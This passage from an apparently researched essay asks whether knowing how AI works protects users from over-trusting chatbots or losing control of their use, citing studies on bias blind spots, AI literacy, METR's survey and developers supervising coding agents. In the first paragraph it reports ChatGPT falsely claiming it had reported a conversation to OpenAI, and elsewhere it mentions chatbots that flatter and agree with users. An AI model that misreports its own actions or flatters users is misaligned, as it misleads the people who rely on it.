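Knowing how a model produces answers does not tell a user whether a particular answer is right. Brooks needed to know mathematics to judge his theory. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at it for the Times, quickly noticed that it mixed technical terms with their everyday meanings. Even Adler briefly believed ChatGPT when he read its false claim that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI, according to ProPakistani's *300 Hours with ChatGPT Drove a Man to Delusion and Paranoia* (2025). Programmers can test code by running it, but they have no such test for whether a character loves them.

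People are also better at seeing bias in others than in themselves. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported two studies of this "bias blind spot", in which people judged how prone they and others were to common errors of reasoning. Those with greater cognitive ability did not have a smaller blind spot, and if anything had a larger one. The engineer's first opinion of Lemoine is an example. However, the studies did not involve chatbots, and people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors, so recognising one's own bias may not be enough to avoid them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, previous experience with AI did not make people less inclined to trust an agreeable chatbot or return to it.

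Knowledge of AI can even go with misplaced confidence. Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their own scores by about four. People with higher AI literacy (a better understanding of AI and how to use it) judged their scores less accurately. This is a correlation, and it concerns misjudged test scores rather than losing control of the time spent with chatbots.

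Finally, skilled users can put more into a chatbot and get more out of it. A programmer can turn a late-night idea into working software, while someone like Ines might only get encouragement. This explains the coding accounts better than the blind spot does. But it predicts heavy use, which is not always escalation, although Ronacher's unused tools suggest that it sometimes is.

### Evidence that knowledge protects

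Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in 2025 that people with lower AI literacy were generally more receptive to using AI, partly because it seemed magical to them. If knowledge makes AI seem less magical, it may stop people from seeking out a companion chatbot, but it might do less for someone who, like the engineer, has already had a conversation that felt magical. No one has tested this directly, and being willing to use AI is different from finding it hard to stop.

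Knowing about a specific error may help more than general expertise. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI increased the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking this was because its staff remembered the earlier gap between perceived and actual speed, though they may also have overcorrected or had different kinds of work. The informed reasoner in the formal models also did much better than the naive one because she knew exactly how the chatbot flattered.

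Working habits matter too. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), researchers observed 13 experienced developers, 9 of whom carefully reviewed every change an agent made. They enjoyed working with agents but kept control of the result. This is evidence about how well they supervised the agents, not how long they used them, but someone who checks each change has regular chances to notice that the work is going badly.

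Published cases cannot show whether skilled users are more or less vulnerable than others, because skilled users may be more likely to write about what happened and journalists may find their cases more surprising. Suppose there are equal numbers of programmers and non-programmers. If programmers' knowledge halves their risk of losing control of their chatbot use, but those who do lose control are ten times as likely to publish an account of it, five out of six published accounts will come from programmers.
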